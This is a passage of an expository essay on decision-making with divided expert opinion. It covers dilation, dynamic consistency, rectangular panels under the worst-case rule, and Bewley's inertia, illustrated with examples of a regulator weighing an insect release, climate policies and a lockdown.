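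Dilation also requires experts to disagree about which result is bad news. As Gong and Meng point out, if any one expert thinks an event makes harm more likely, that expert must also think its absence makes harm less likely. With only two possible counts, the top of the range can therefore rise after both only if one expert regards a large catch as bad news and another a small one. Experts who agree on which count is worrying can differ widely about the size of the danger without any dilation.

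Even when the range widens, the verdict may not change. If a harmful insect would cause a loss of 3 instead of 5, release would be worth $1-4p$. The advisers would value it at 0.6 before the count, and the more pessimistic of them would still value it at 0.2 afterward. The regulator would release by consensus on every occasion. Dilation can reverse a verdict only if the wider range crosses the probability at which release stops being worthwhile, which is 1 in 6 in the original example.

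### Planned changes and broken plans

A regulator can approve a product and later withdraw it without breaking her plan. With A as her only adviser, she would release if she had to decide today. If she could wait, she would plan to release only after a small catch, so she withholds when the traps come up full. This is ordinary learning that her plan already provided for, though an outsider may see it as a change of mind.

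In a *departure after one result*, the regulator makes the plan that ranks highest under her rule and keeps to it after some results, but after another result a different action ranks highest under the same rule. In a sure reversal, by contrast, her verdict between two options changes whatever the result. Bastianello and colleagues prove that a sure reversal cannot happen to a decision maker who satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism, because if she ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$ after every possible result, she must also do so beforehand.

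Their own climate example falls just short of a sure reversal. In it, policy $f$ succeeds if climate sensitivity is low or high, and policy $g$ succeeds if it is medium or high. The experts disagree only about how to divide a probability of 2/3 between medium and high. The government now expects an interim result tomorrow, which will show that sensitivity is either high or "low or medium". The experts at the two ends of the range give the policies these chances of success.

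| Chance of success | Expert with "medium" at 1/6 | Expert with "medium" at 1/2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, beforehand | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $g$, beforehand | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| $f$, after "low or medium" | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| $g$, after "low or medium" | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |

Before the interim result, the government chooses $g$, as it did when no such result was due. If it learns that sensitivity is low or medium, the worst-case probability of success is 2/5 for $f$ and 1/3 for $g$, so it switches to $f$. If it learns that sensitivity is high, both policies are certain to succeed and it is indifferent between them.

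The tie disappears if $f$ yields 10.5 instead of 10 when sensitivity is high. Before the interim result, the lowest expected payoff of $f$ is then about 5.1, still well below the 6.7 for $g$, so the government again initially prefers $g$. But it now prefers $f$ after either result, so it is certain to reverse its choice.

No expert changes sides in the original example. The one with "medium" at 1/6 prefers $f$ before the result and after "low or medium", and the one with "medium" at 1/2 prefers $g$ both times. There is also no dilation, because nobody has any doubt left after "high". The government's verdict changes because the experts no longer agree about $g$ once high sensitivity is ruled out. Their agreed 2/3 for $g$ combines the chances of medium and high sensitivity, and an expert who thinks medium sensitivity less likely thinks high sensitivity more likely.

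The verdict in the insect case can reverse for the same reason. The experts agree that the total chance of harm is 10% but disagree about the parts that make up that total, and the interim result separates those parts.

### A unanimous verdict against lockdown

In the climate example, the experts disagreed from the start. Bastianello and colleagues also give an example in which the government begins with a consensus and loses it. A virus is spreading that may be extremely deadly, a false alarm that kills nobody, or a known seasonal flu with a very low fatality rate. All the epidemiologists assign a probability of 1/3 to the deadly virus. Their probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90, and they assign the remainder to flu.

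The government cares about its popularity. A lockdown will make it popular if the virus is deadly and unpopular otherwise, and staying open will do the reverse. Every expert therefore gives staying open a 2/3 chance of success and lockdown a 1/3 chance, so the government keeps the country open by consensus.

Doctors will soon be able to recognise the virus if it is flu. Suppose they report that it isn't. If an expert put a false alarm at probability $p$, her probability that the virus is deadly is now

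$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + p}.$$

This is 30/31 (about 97%) for the expert with $p = 1/90$ and 30/89 (about 34%) for the expert with $p = 59/90$. The worst case is therefore 30/89 for lockdown and 1/31 for staying open. The experts no longer agree, and the government locks the country down.

The government departs from its plan to stay open only if flu is ruled out. Bastianello and colleagues note that if the virus turns out to be flu, the government won't regret having stayed open. It also hadn't planned to lock down whenever flu was ruled out. Beforehand, the plan "lock down unless it is flu" would succeed if the virus was deadly or was flu, and the most pessimistic expert put the probability of that at 31/90, about 0.34. For staying open throughout, the lowest probability of success was 2/3.

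The later decision may not be the foolish one. Once the doctors have ruled out flu, every expert considers the deadly virus more likely than before, and some consider it nearly certain. A government that locked down on that news would be responding to evidence, but its decision would conflict with its own earlier ranking, in which it preferred to stay open even if flu was ruled out. The example is also artificial because it measures success only by popularity and gives the same reward for correctly locking down as for correctly staying open. A government that gave more weight to deaths from the virus might have locked down from the start.

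### Why sure reversals end in withholding

In the insect example, the regulator releases first and withholds later. The opposite sure reversal, withholding today and releasing tomorrow whatever the count, cannot occur if withholding has a fixed value. Let $w$ be that value, $f$ be release, and $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be the possible results.

1. Suppose release passes the worst-case test after every result. Then for each $E_i$, the lowest expected utility that any expert gives to $f$ is at least $w$.
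2. If the lowest value is at least $w$, so are all the others. Every expert $P$ therefore has $E_P[u(f)\mid E_i] \ge w$ for every $i$.
3. An expert's valuation before the result is the average of her valuations after it, weighted by her probabilities for the results:
$$E_P[u(f)] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(E_i)\,E_P[u(f)\mid E_i].$$
4. An average of numbers that are all at least $w$ is itself at least $w$. So every expert valued release at $w$ or more beforehand.

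So if release would beat withholding after every count, the regulator already has a consensus for it today. But release can fail after every count and still have a consensus today because, by step 2, failure means only that *some* expert objects after each result, and it may be a different expert each time. B objects after a small catch and A after a large one, while neither objects today.

Gong and Meng use the same averaging argument to show that, under expert-by-expert updating, the lowest probability for an event cannot rise after every possible result, and the highest cannot fall after every one. Caprio and Seidenfeld show that, with finitely many possible results, a panel's range cannot be certain to narrow within its old limits. It can, however, be certain to widen around them. Gong and Meng consider guaranteed narrowing just as strange as dilation. They ask why, if a thought experiment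 that couldn't fail would eliminate some probabilities, we didn't eliminate them at the start.

A range can still become shorter after every possible result if it also moves. For example, the earlier panel has probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 and a signal that all its members consider 80% reliable. Its range moves to about 0.63 to 0.90 if the signal appears and to about 0.10 to 0.37 if it doesn't. Each new range is shorter than the old one but extends beyond it at one end.

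The asymmetry depends on the value of withholding being known. Suppose the regulator is considering a different insect that everybody knows is harmless and that costs 1 to release. If she withholds it, a crop pest may spread and cause a loss of 6. Both advisers put the chance of a spread at 10%, but as before, they disagree about how to interpret a trap count of the pest. A would put the chance at 20% after a large catch and 0% after a small one, and B would do the reverse.

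Before the count, both advisers value withholding at −0.6, which is better than the −1 for release, so the regulator withholds by consensus. Whichever result the count gives, one adviser then values withholding at −1.2 and the other values it at 0. The regulator goes by the lowest value, which is now worse than −1, so she releases. The proof fails at step 2 because release beats only the lowest value of withholding after each count, and the adviser who values withholding at 0 would still prefer it.

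So a sure reversal does not always favour caution in the everyday sense. In both insect examples, the count makes the experts disagree about one option, and the regulator moves from it to an option whose value they all know. When an agency treats withholding as worth 0 in every state, all its sure reversals end in withholding. If it assesses the dangers of withholding as carefully as those of release, they may end in either release or withholding. The proof also works if the value of withholding varies with the result, as long as the experts agree on that value after each result.

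### Updating the panel differently

The regulator can instead use *maximum-likelihood updating*, which keeps only the revised opinions of the experts who had given the observed result the highest probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1993. In the lockdown example, the expert who gave "not flu" the highest probability had given a false alarm a probability of 59/90. By that expert's revised figures, staying open has about a 66% chance of success and lockdown about 34%, so the government stays open, as it had planned.

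But it does so by ignoring the expert who now gives the deadly virus a probability of 97%, because this expert had thought flu more likely. That seems a poor reason to dismiss the warning. The method also doesn't help the insect regulator. A and B both gave each count a probability of one half, so she keeps both experts and the reversal remains.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, Beissner and Zierhut (2022) compare the two methods of updating in a market whose traders follow the unanimity rule. Their example has four states. One trader gives the second and third states a probability of 1/4 each, but doesn't know how the remaining half divides between the first and fourth. An interim result will show whether the true state is one of the first two or one of the last two.

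The event "second or third state" starts with a probability of exactly 1/2. Expert-by-expert updating dilates this to a range from 1/3 to 1 after either result. Maximum-likelihood updating avoids dilation, but it lowers the probability to exactly 1/3 after either result. Using this rule, the trader would pay 0.49 today for a ticket worth 1 if the event occurs, and tomorrow would sell the same ticket for 0.34 whatever the result. Gong and Meng call such a one-way shift a *sure loss* and consider it worse than dilation for anyone who treats probabilities as betting prices.

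Beissner and Zierhut prove that the conflict is general. Among updating methods consistent with Bayes' rule, only expert-by-expert updating guarantees for every panel that the unanimity ranking stays dynamically consistent. Only maximum-likelihood updating guarantees for every panel that uncertainty won't spread, in a sense they define, to events whose probabilities were known. The conflict disappears for rectangular panels, so Bastianello and colleagues keep expert-by-expert updating and enlarge the panel until it is rectangular.

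### When the verdict holds

If the experts agree on what each result would mean, the regulator will have no reason to abandon its plan when the result arrives. Suppose A and B both accept that harm has a probability of 20% after a large catch and 0% after a small one. A gives a large catch a probability of 50% and B gives it 30%, so beforehand they put harm at 10% and 6%. Once the catch is counted, they agree on the probability of harm. Both therefore favour the plan "release only after a small catch", which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B, and the regulator can follow it whatever the count. The same is true of any panel whose members will agree after every result. They will also agree on what to do then, so the plan that combines those choices is the best one for every expert beforehand.

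Experts can also keep disagreeing without causing trouble if the same one is always the most pessimistic. Suppose A puts the probability of harm at 10% and adviser C puts it at 20%. Both now think that a large catch has an 80% probability if the insect is harmful and a 20% probability if it is harmless. After a small catch, A puts harm at about 3% and C at about 6%. After a large one, they put it at about 31% and 50%. C is more pessimistic than A about release before the count and after either result, and places a lower value than A on every plan that involves some release. A regulator who uses the worst case therefore acts as C alone would and keeps to the original plan.

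The trial is also useful in this case. If the regulator had to decide today, C's objection would make her withhold. After a small catch, both advisers put the probability of harm well below the threshold of 1 in 6, so she can release by consensus.

If withholding has a fixed value and every expert favours release before the trial, a reversal is not certain as long as at least one possible result would not lower any expert's valuation of release. After that result, all of them would still favour release. The regulator can check for such a result before the trial by asking each adviser how each possible count would change her estimate. In A and B's case, the answers would have revealed the problem, since each count would alarm one of them. The regulator could not have seen it from their probabilities of harm, which were identical.

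Bastianello and colleagues add that options whose outcomes depend only on the interim result cause no conflict. For example, if a farmer's compensation depends only on the trap count, then once staff have counted, he knows what he will receive, even if experts still disagree about harm.

A longer trial may bring A's and B's opinions back together, but the regulator can't rely on it. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen describe a standard Bayesian defence that differences in starting opinion fade as evidence accumulates. They also report the reply of Seidenfeld and co-authors that the short run is often of greater interest. A regulator who must rule after one season's count has only the short run to go on. Even in the long run, dilation persists in certain statistical models, as *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows.

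## Adding opinions to the panel so that the verdict holds

The regulator withdraws her approval of the insect because she relies on B after a small catch and on A after a large one. Bastianello and colleagues propose that she take this combination into account from the start, in effect by adding to the panel an imaginary adviser who reads a small catch as B does and a large catch as A does. This adviser puts the chance of harm at 20% whatever the catch, so the regulator refuses the release on the first day and has no approval to withdraw later.

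### Rectangular panels

An expert's distribution has two parts: her probabilities for the possible results, and her updated opinion after each one. A panel is *rectangular* if combining parts from different members always gives a distribution that is already on the panel. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) describes the case of two possible results, in which such a panel independently combines an opinion after one result, an opinion after the other, and the weight on each result.

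Most panels are not rectangular, but a regulator can enlarge any panel until it is:

1. Update every expert on every possible result.
2. For each result, choose any expert's updated opinion.
3. Weight these opinions by any one expert's probabilities for the results.

Each set of choices produces one opinion, and the enlarged panel contains them all. If the possible results are $E_1, \dots, E_n$, it is

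$$r(C) = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_0(E_i)\, P_i(\cdot \mid E_i) \;:\; P_0, P_1, \dots, P_n \in C \right\}.$$

The original experts stay on the panel because the regulator may choose the same expert at every step. For the insect, the recipe adds two extreme composite opinions and mixtures. A and B both give each count a probability of one half, so it doesn't matter whose weights the regulator uses.

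| Opinion | Harm after a small catch | Harm after a large catch | Harm overall | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0.4 |
| B | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0.4 |
| B after small, A after large | 20% | 20% | 20% | −0.2 |
| A after small, B after large | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The recipe works because of a theorem in Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*. They proved that a decision maker who applies the worst-case rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when her panel is rectangular and she updates it expert by expert. One direction is easy to see. Let $m_i(f)$ be the lowest expected utility that any expert gives to option $f$ after result $E_i$. On a rectangular panel, the most pessimistic opinion after one result can sit alongside the most pessimistic opinion after another, so

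$$\min_{Q \in r(C)} E_Q[u(f)] \;=\; \min_{P_0 \in C} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_0(E_i)\, m_i(f).$$

The regulator's valuation today is therefore an average of her worst-case valuations tomorrow. If the worst case for $f$ is at least as good as the worst case for $g$ after every result, it is also at least as good today, so a sure reversal cannot happen. This equation fails on the original insect panel, where the left side is 0.4 and the right side is −0.2.

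The other direction of the theorem guarantees only that if a panel isn't rectangular, the worst-case rule is inconsistent for some pair of options, which may not be the pair before the regulator. For example, A and B never led her to change her verdict when a harmful insect would cost only 3.

### Which opinions may join

A regulator could get a rectangular panel much more easily by keeping one expert and dismissing the rest, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective procedure for finding the best one. She would also be consistent if she admitted every conceivable distribution, but she would then be ignoring her advisers altogether. Bastianello and colleagues therefore set conditions on the new panel, stated in terms of its unanimity ranking, $\succsim^{**}$, and the old panel's, $\succsim^*$.

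The new ranking $\succsim^{**}$ must be a *reassessment* of the old ranking $\succsim^*$, which means that if $f \succsim^{**} g$, then $f \succsim^* g$. The regulator has learned nothing new, so she may drop a unanimous ranking but may not create or reverse one. This amounts to keeping every original expert and possibly adding others. Two further conditions limit whom she may add.

- *Ex-Post Coherence*: for every possible result $E$, if $f \succsim^*_E g$, then $f \succsim^{**}_E g$.
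- *Ex-Ante Coherence*: if the outcomes of $f$ and $g$ depend only on the result, and $f \succsim^* g$, then $f \succsim^{**} g$.

Both conditions are meant to keep the enlarged panel in agreement with the original one wherever the original causes no inconsistency. Ex-Post Coherence requires a candidate opinion to match some original expert's updated opinion after each result, though the expert may differ from one result to the next. Ex-Ante Coherence requires the candidate's probabilities for the results to match those of some original expert. The composite that puts the insect's harm at 20% passes both tests. An adviser who put harm at 50% after a large catch would fail Ex-Post Coherence, and one who gave a large catch a probability of 80% would fail Ex-Ante Coherence.

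Several panels may satisfy these conditions. Bastianello and colleagues choose the largest and call its unanimity ranking the *coherent precautionary reassessment*. Their main theorem is that the recipe produces this panel. It is also the smallest rectangular panel that contains all the original experts, so the regulator would lose consistency by removing an opinion and coherence by adding one.

The climate example shows why adding only some of the recipe's opinions isn't enough. The recipe adds two extreme opinions, one that puts low, medium and high sensitivity at 20%, 30% and 50%, and another that puts them at about 56%, 28% and 17%. If the government admits only the first, both coherence conditions hold, but the worst-case chances of success are still 1/2 for policy $f$ and 2/3 for policy $g$, so the original inconsistency remains.

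Bastianello and colleagues write that the same thing happens if only the opinion with "low" at 56% joins. That appears to be a slip, since this opinion alone lowers the worst case for $g$ to 4/9 and makes $f$ the better choice from the start. Their conclusion still stands, because the inconsistency appears with other policies. For example, suppose one policy yields 10 if sensitivity is low and another yields 5 unless it is high. With only that opinion added to the panel, the first policy has the higher worst-case expected payoff beforehand (about 3.3 against 2.5), but the second has the higher one after "low or medium" (5 against 4). After "high", both yield nothing.

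### The new verdicts

In all three of the earlier examples, the enlarged panel changes the first decision.

| Option | Worst case, original panel | Worst case, enlarged panel |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policy $f$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Climate policy $g$ | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Lock down | 1/3 | 31/267 (about 0.116) |
| Stay open | 2/3 | 4/93 (about 0.043) |
| Release the insect | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Withhold the insect | 0 | 0 |

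For the climate policies, the lowest value of $g$ now comes from a composite opinion. The expert who gives "medium" a probability of 1/2 supplies the probability of high sensitivity, which is 1/6. The expert who gives "medium" a probability of 1/6 supplies the updated opinion that, if sensitivity is not high, it is low with probability 2/3. Policy $g$ fails only if sensitivity is low, which has probability $5/6 \times 2/3 = 5/9$ under the composite. The lowest value of $f$ still comes from a real expert, so it is unchanged. The government now chooses $f$ from the start and keeps to it.

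The lockdown figures move much further. Staying open fails if the virus is deadly, and all the real epidemiologists put the probability of that at one third. Combining one epidemiologist's 1/90 probability of flu with another's 30/31 probability that the virus is deadly if it isn't flu gives 89/93, or about 96%. The lowest composite puts it at about 12%. The government locks down because the lowest chance of success is 0.116 for locking down and only 0.043 for staying open, although both numbers come from composite opinions that no epidemiologist holds.

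This verdict looks less strange if the government may wait for the doctors. On the enlarged panel, the plan "lock down unless it is flu" has a worst-case chance of success of 31/90, about 0.34, the highest of any plan, and the government will carry it out. The plan had the same value on the original panel, so the enlargement removes the inconsistency only by lowering the value of staying open. The enlarged panel recommends a lockdown for everyone only when the government must choose one policy for both results.

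Adding the composite opinions doesn't change the verdicts reached after the results, because each composite, once updated on a result, matches one original expert's updated opinion or a mixture of several. The insect regulator therefore withholds in the end with or without the remedy. If the release could not begin before the count anyway, she gains by keeping the company from preparing for a release that will never happen. She doesn't recover the 0.4 that both advisers expect from releasing regardless of the count. She could secure that only by binding herself to her first approval.

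The remedy does not always lead to a refusal, either. If the loss from a harmful insect were 3 instead of 5, release would have an expected value of 0.2 under the composite with harm at 20%, and the enlarged panel would approve it unanimously.

### Opinions that nobody holds

It is easier to see how odd the composites are in the urn version of the climate example, where everybody knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The composite that lowers the value of $g$ describes an urn with 50 red balls, 25 blue and 15 green. This opinion has a veto on the enlarged panel, even though no expert believes it and anyone who knows how the urn was filled can rule it out.

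The conflict with the experts is sharpest in the insect case, where both advisers value release above withholding and the regulator refuses it. Once the composites are added, the final ranking still meets the Consistency condition for the enlarged panel, but it no longer respects every consensus of the real advisers. A company could tell the regulator that, by her own values and on the evidence of every expert she consulted, she is making the worse choice. Bastianello and colleagues want to spare her the embarrassment of a decision she is sure to regret, but it isn't obvious that facing this objection would be less embarrassing.

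As Bastianello and colleagues describe it, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2021) keep the original panel for the unanimity ranking and use the enlarged one only for the worst case. They adapt the Consistency and Default to Certainty conditions to a setting with several stages. Some such change is necessary because the insect case violates the original Consistency condition. This seems the more candid way to present the remedy, because the regulator admits that her real advisers agree and says that she will sometimes overrule them.

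Bastianello and colleagues reply that a scheduled result can increase a decision maker's uncertainty today if it splits a category she knows more about as a whole than in parts. In the climate example, tomorrow's news may leave the government having to judge "medium" by itself, and the experts know much less about that than about "medium or high". On this view, the agreed 2/3 was reliable only as long as "medium or high" would not be split, and the composites represent the doubt that the news introduces.

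This has some force as an account of how a planner should think about her own future choices, but it is hard to accept as a claim about the evidence, because the number of red balls doesn't depend on whether somebody will later announce that the ball is green. Epstein and Schneider are more guarded about this example. They find the original preference for $g$ intuitive, and they note that enlarging the panel restores consistency "at the cost of reversing the ranking". They conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic in settings like the urn.

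They also distinguish the models that a decision maker considers possible from the set of distributions that she uses to evaluate options. The second set may reflect her reasoning about later stages as well as her evidence, so nobody has to believe that there are 50 red balls. The composite records that the decision maker will be pessimistic in one direction after one result and in a different direction after another. But if that is all it does, it is a poor reason to tell two advisers who agree that they are wrong.

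How much this matters depends on why the advisers agree. The number of red balls is known to be 30, and the composites contradict that. A and B's shared 10%, however, may be a coincidence. A worries that the insect will persist, and B that it will escape. Each could be right about that danger and wrong to dismiss the other, in which case the probability of harm would be 20% whatever the count. The regulator ought then to have considered the composite as a hypothesis. She could ask A whether B's interpretation of a small catch is compatible with A's interpretation of a large one. But the recipe doesn't use the answer, since it admits every combination, whether or not it makes sense.

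### Whoever sets the timetable

Whether a panel is rectangular depends on what the next result will reveal. Suppose tomorrow's news will show whether climate sensitivity is low, instead of whether it is high. All the experts put "low" at one third, so they agree on the weights and can disagree only once the news is "not low". Every combination therefore reproduces an opinion already on the panel. Epstein and Schneider make the same point about the urn, whose panel is already rectangular if the news is whether the ball is red.

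The government prefers $g$, by 2/3 to 1/2, if it is due to receive this news or no news at all. It prefers $f$, by 1/2 to 4/9, if it is due to receive news about high sensitivity. The experts, their evidence and the two policies are the same in each case.

The theory takes the timetable as given, but in practice somebody draws it up. Under the remedy, a person who wants the insect refused only needs to get a trap count onto the schedule, without persuading either adviser. The count also leads to a refusal under the original rule, but only once it has taken place. The company might propose a different test that both advisers would read in the same way, or ask the staff to seal the count until all the uncertainty is gone.

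Suppose the regulator must make a final decision today, and staff will count the traps only to satisfy a biologist's curiosity. No second ruling can contradict the first, but the recipe still adds the composites, because it depends on which results are due and not on whether anybody can use them. She therefore turns down a release that both advisers value at 0.4. Bastianello and colleagues could answer that she would regret an approval after either count. But she knows that the regret is coming, and each adviser expects to feel it after at most one of the counts, so it seems a weak reason to give up the benefit.

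The dependence on the timetable is hard to avoid. Savochkin and colleagues call rectangular panels a partial solution, which works if the structure and timing of the information stay fixed. *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, 2017) cites a proof by Epstein and Le Breton that consistency under *every* possible timetable rules out aversion to unknown odds. So a regulator who wants to keep both the worst-case rule and a divided panel must tailor the panel to a particular schedule. If an unscheduled result arrives, she may face the same reversal as before.

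Riedel and colleagues also point out that dynamic consistency guarantees that information never has negative value. This guarantee holds for a fixed panel, but in the insect case the regulator enlarges the panel because a count is due. By both advisers' estimates, the announcement leaves her 0.4 worse off.

### More results, more combinations

With two advisers and one trap count, the recipe has three places to fill: the probabilities of the results, the opinion after "few" and the opinion after "many". Either adviser can fill each place, so there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations, though some are the same for A and B. With two successive counts, there are seven places and 128 combinations, and with three, there are 15 places and 32,768 combinations.

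The regulator never has to list the added opinions. Epstein and Schneider show that she can work backwards, finding the worst case at the last stage, using it to find the worst case at the stage before, and so on. This keeps the computation manageable, but the pessimism can build up from stage to stage.

A deliberately extreme example has a panel of eight advisers and three trap counts. Each count can be small or large, so there are eight possible sequences, which all the advisers consider equally likely. They all put the probability of harm at 10%, but each assigns the whole 10% to a different sequence. The value of release then depends on how many of the counts the regulator will see before all the uncertainty is gone.

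| Counts due | Highest harm on the enlarged panel | Lowest value of release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.4 |
| One | 20% | −0.2 |
| Two | 40% | −1.4 |
| Three | 80% | −3.8 |

Each additional count doubles the highest probability of harm, even though no adviser has changed her mind and all eight still value release at 0.4. Real experts will rarely disagree so neatly, but an agency that schedules more reports to monitor a release more closely may find that this remedy makes the release look more dangerous before any report arrives.

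A related worry arises in robust control, a branch of engineering that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted to economics. They start from a reference model and include every model within a certain distance of it. The limit applies to the total departure over all periods, so a model that differs greatly from the reference in one period must stay closer to it in the others. Such a set isn't rectangular. Epstein and Schneider would enlarge it until it is, which brings back models that the analyst had excluded as too far from the reference. They describe this as the smallest enlargement that backward reasoning requires. In the urn example, enlarging the set overturns an intuitive choice. They know of no such case here, but admit that they cannot prove there is none.

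Hansen and Sargent keep the smaller set but update it differently. They fix a plan at the start and find the model under which it does worst. Later, they admit only models that, from that point on, are at least as close to the reference as this worst-case model. This prevents the worst cases from accumulating without limit, but it makes the models admitted after a result depend on the initial plan.

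Epstein and Schneider are most confident about rectangular panels when experts' doubts concern one step at a time. In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by one unit each period, and the decision maker knows only a range for the probability of an upward move. If the true probability can lie anywhere in that range each period, regardless of its earlier values, then every combination of probabilities across periods is possible. An agency whose advisers disagree about next month's weather, and separately about the month after, is in roughly this position. This does not describe A and B, because each has a single account of the insect that covers both counts.

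### Choosing a smaller panel

Since the full enlargement is so pessimistic, a regulator might look for a rectangular panel inside the original one. Riedel and colleagues show that in the urn example this leaves her with a single distribution. Suppose she keeps two opinions that both give red a probability of one third but differ about blue. If she combines the weights of one with the updated opinion of the other, the probability of red moves away from one third, and the combination falls outside the original panel. The same happens with the insect panel, where combining two different mixtures of A and B always gives a total other than 10%. Without opinions from outside the panel, the regulator would have to settle on one distribution and effectively give up the worst-case rule.

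This is the best argument for admitting composites. Riedel and colleagues call it "overselection" when a decision maker uses distributions that her information excludes, and they consider it desirable when the information and the timetable are incompatible. Under their axioms, however, she may select any rectangular part of the enlarged panel, and so choose how cautious to be.

In the insect example, this freedom can restore the original verdict. Suppose the regulator decides in advance to consider only probabilities of harm between 5% and 15% after either count. Combining these in every way gives a rectangular panel on which the overall probability of harm also lies between 5% and 15%. The lowest value of release is then $1 - 6 \times 0.15 = 0.1$, both today and after either count, so she approves the release and never withdraws her approval. But this panel excludes both A and B, because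 each puts the probability of harm at 0% after one count and 20% after the other, and both figures are outside her range.

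## The case for a veto: unanimous agreement to leave the status quo

Enlarging the panel gives the insect regulator a steady verdict, but it lets opinions that nobody holds overrule two advisers who agree. Bewley offers another way to deal with the split that the count causes. In his theory, a decision maker leaves the *status quo*, the option that stays in force if she decides nothing, only for an option that every expert gives a higher expected utility, so any one expert can veto a change.

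Bewley calls this *inertia* and treats it as an extra assumption that a rational person may adopt but doesn't have to. For him, a rational person does the best she can for her own interests and values, using reason and the information she has. When the experts are divided, moving would be as rational as staying by that standard.

One reason to adopt a veto is that a regulator who chooses arbitrarily whenever experts disagree can lose money for nothing. Suppose two advisers value release at 0.4 and −0.2, and both value withholding at 0. The regulator pays a fee worth 0.1 to start the release, which lowers its value to 0.3 or −0.3, so the advisers still disagree. Later she pays another 0.1 to cancel. Both advisers value this outcome at −0.2, which one considers worse than continuing the release and the other considers better. She is back where she started and 0.2 worse off, although neither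 step went against a consensus. Economists call this a money pump. Under a veto she never takes the first step, because one adviser objects to it. Bewley notes that a planner who foresaw the whole sequence would also avoid the trap, since she would reject any plan that every expert ranks below another.

Inertia and the worst-case rule can lead to different decisions even when no interim result is due. In the example where the crop pest may spread, the regulator using the worst-case rule released the insect over adviser C's objection. Under inertia, C's objection is enough to keep the insect in the laboratory, however much A fears the pest. If the insect were already in the fields, A or B could block a recall that C wanted.

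### After the trap count

Before the count, withholding is the status quo and both advisers prefer release, so the regulator approves it. A plan to release after only one of the two possible counts would fail, because one adviser considers that plan worse than withholding. Releasing whatever the count is the only plan that both advisers prefer to withholding.

The advisers disagree whether the catch is small or large, so the status quo remains. If the insect is still in the laboratory, and the regulator treats that as the status quo, it stays there. If the company has already released it, it stays in the fields, even if the company could recall every insect at no cost, because A would veto a recall after a small catch and B would veto one after a large catch.

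If the regulator treats the laboratory as the status quo, the sure reversal therefore returns, and she contradicts herself even though she has given up the worst-case rule.

Bewley's own definition of the starting point avoids this. He compares new alternatives with *planned behavior*, which need not be inaction. Once the regulator has approved the release, it is her plan, even before any insect is released, and she needs both advisers to agree before she abandons it. They never do, so she releases the insect after either count. She therefore gets the 0.4 that both advisers expected, which she could not get by enlarging the panel.

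The drawback is that she goes ahead even when one of her two advisers has become alarmed. The lockdown example shows how serious this can be. The government plans to stay open. After doctors rule out flu, one epidemiologist is almost certain that the virus is deadly, but the least worried one still prefers to stay open, and that single objection blocks the lockdown. The veto protects the riskier course here simply because the government had already chosen it, even though people usually think of a veto as a precaution.

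### Who decides what the status quo is

In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) describe the status quo as doing nothing or keeping to one's current or previous decision. These are usually the same, but they differ after the regulator's approval, because doing nothing leaves the insect in the laboratory and keeping to her decision puts it in the fields. Her verdict then depends on which description she adopts, and the experts' probabilities don't determine which one she should choose.

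Under an inertia rule, whoever writes the regulations can decide the outcome of a disagreement in advance by choosing what counts as the status quo. If a permit lapses after five years, the regulator needs unanimous support to renew it, but if it never lapses, she needs unanimous support to cancel it. A company would therefore want its product in use before the rule took effect, and its opponents would want every existing use to require a new application. The rule could also lead to opposite decisions about two insects, despite identical evidence about them, because one had escaped years ago and the other was new, whereas the worst-case rule would treat them alike.

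The order of applications also matters. Suppose all the advisers would rather release either of two rival insects than neither, but disagree about which is better. The advisers approve whichever is proposed first, and the other can't replace it. Bewley accepts this kind of result. In his theory, two people with the same preferences may choose differently, and neither will later want to switch.

There may still be good reasons to respect a default. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider employees who don't know how much to pay into a pension. If a benevolent administration generally makes the most common choice the default, an employee with too little information might do well to accept it. The default then carries information, although people who copy one another can also all end up making the same bad choice. The same reasoning would support withholding as the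 default if a legislature had chosen it after studying earlier releases, but it would not support a status quo that exists only because somebody released an organism before asking.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in experiments that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often, and found the same bias in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programs. Bewley cites work by Einhorn and Hogarth on insurance against events of vague probability, in which buyers tended to offer less than sellers asked, even when the buyers themselves would suffer the loss. This fits inertia better than it fits the worst-case rule, under which people exposed to a loss should be keen to insure. Ellsberg's urn doesn't test inertia, since Bewley's theory leaves those choices open. None of this shows that a public agency should behave the same way, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser themselves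 call the habit a bias.

Inertia is especially risky for someone who hasn't planned for a foreseeable event. In an example of Bewley's, a person borrows against a future income of either 3 or 5, with the probability of the lower income somewhere between 1/6 and 1/3. Before the income arrives, an insurer may offer cover against the lower figure. If he ignores this possibility when he borrows, inertia keeps him uninsured when the offer comes, because buying looks worthwhile at a probability of 1/3 but not at 1/6. If he had planned to borrow slightly more and buy a little cover, he would have been better off at every probability in the range. A regulator who forgot about the trap count when she made her first decision could be in a similar position. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* shows that a decision maker sometimes doesn't need detailed contingent plans,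 but the insurance example shows that she can't count on this.

### Two virologists and 27 plans

The unanimity rule can also help a decision maker who has no natural status quo. She can use it to discard plans that the whole panel considers inferior, then choose among the rest. Ekholm and Baker say one plan *dominates* another if every expert values it at least as highly and at least one values it more.

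In the example of the laboratory that learns the virus strain after a month, vaccine α targets strain A, β targets strain B, and γ may work against both. The manager wants as many effective vaccines as possible, and the two virologists disagree about the vaccines as well as the strains. For example, virologist 1 gives γ a 30% chance of being effective against strain A after two months of work, and virologist 2 gives it 80%.

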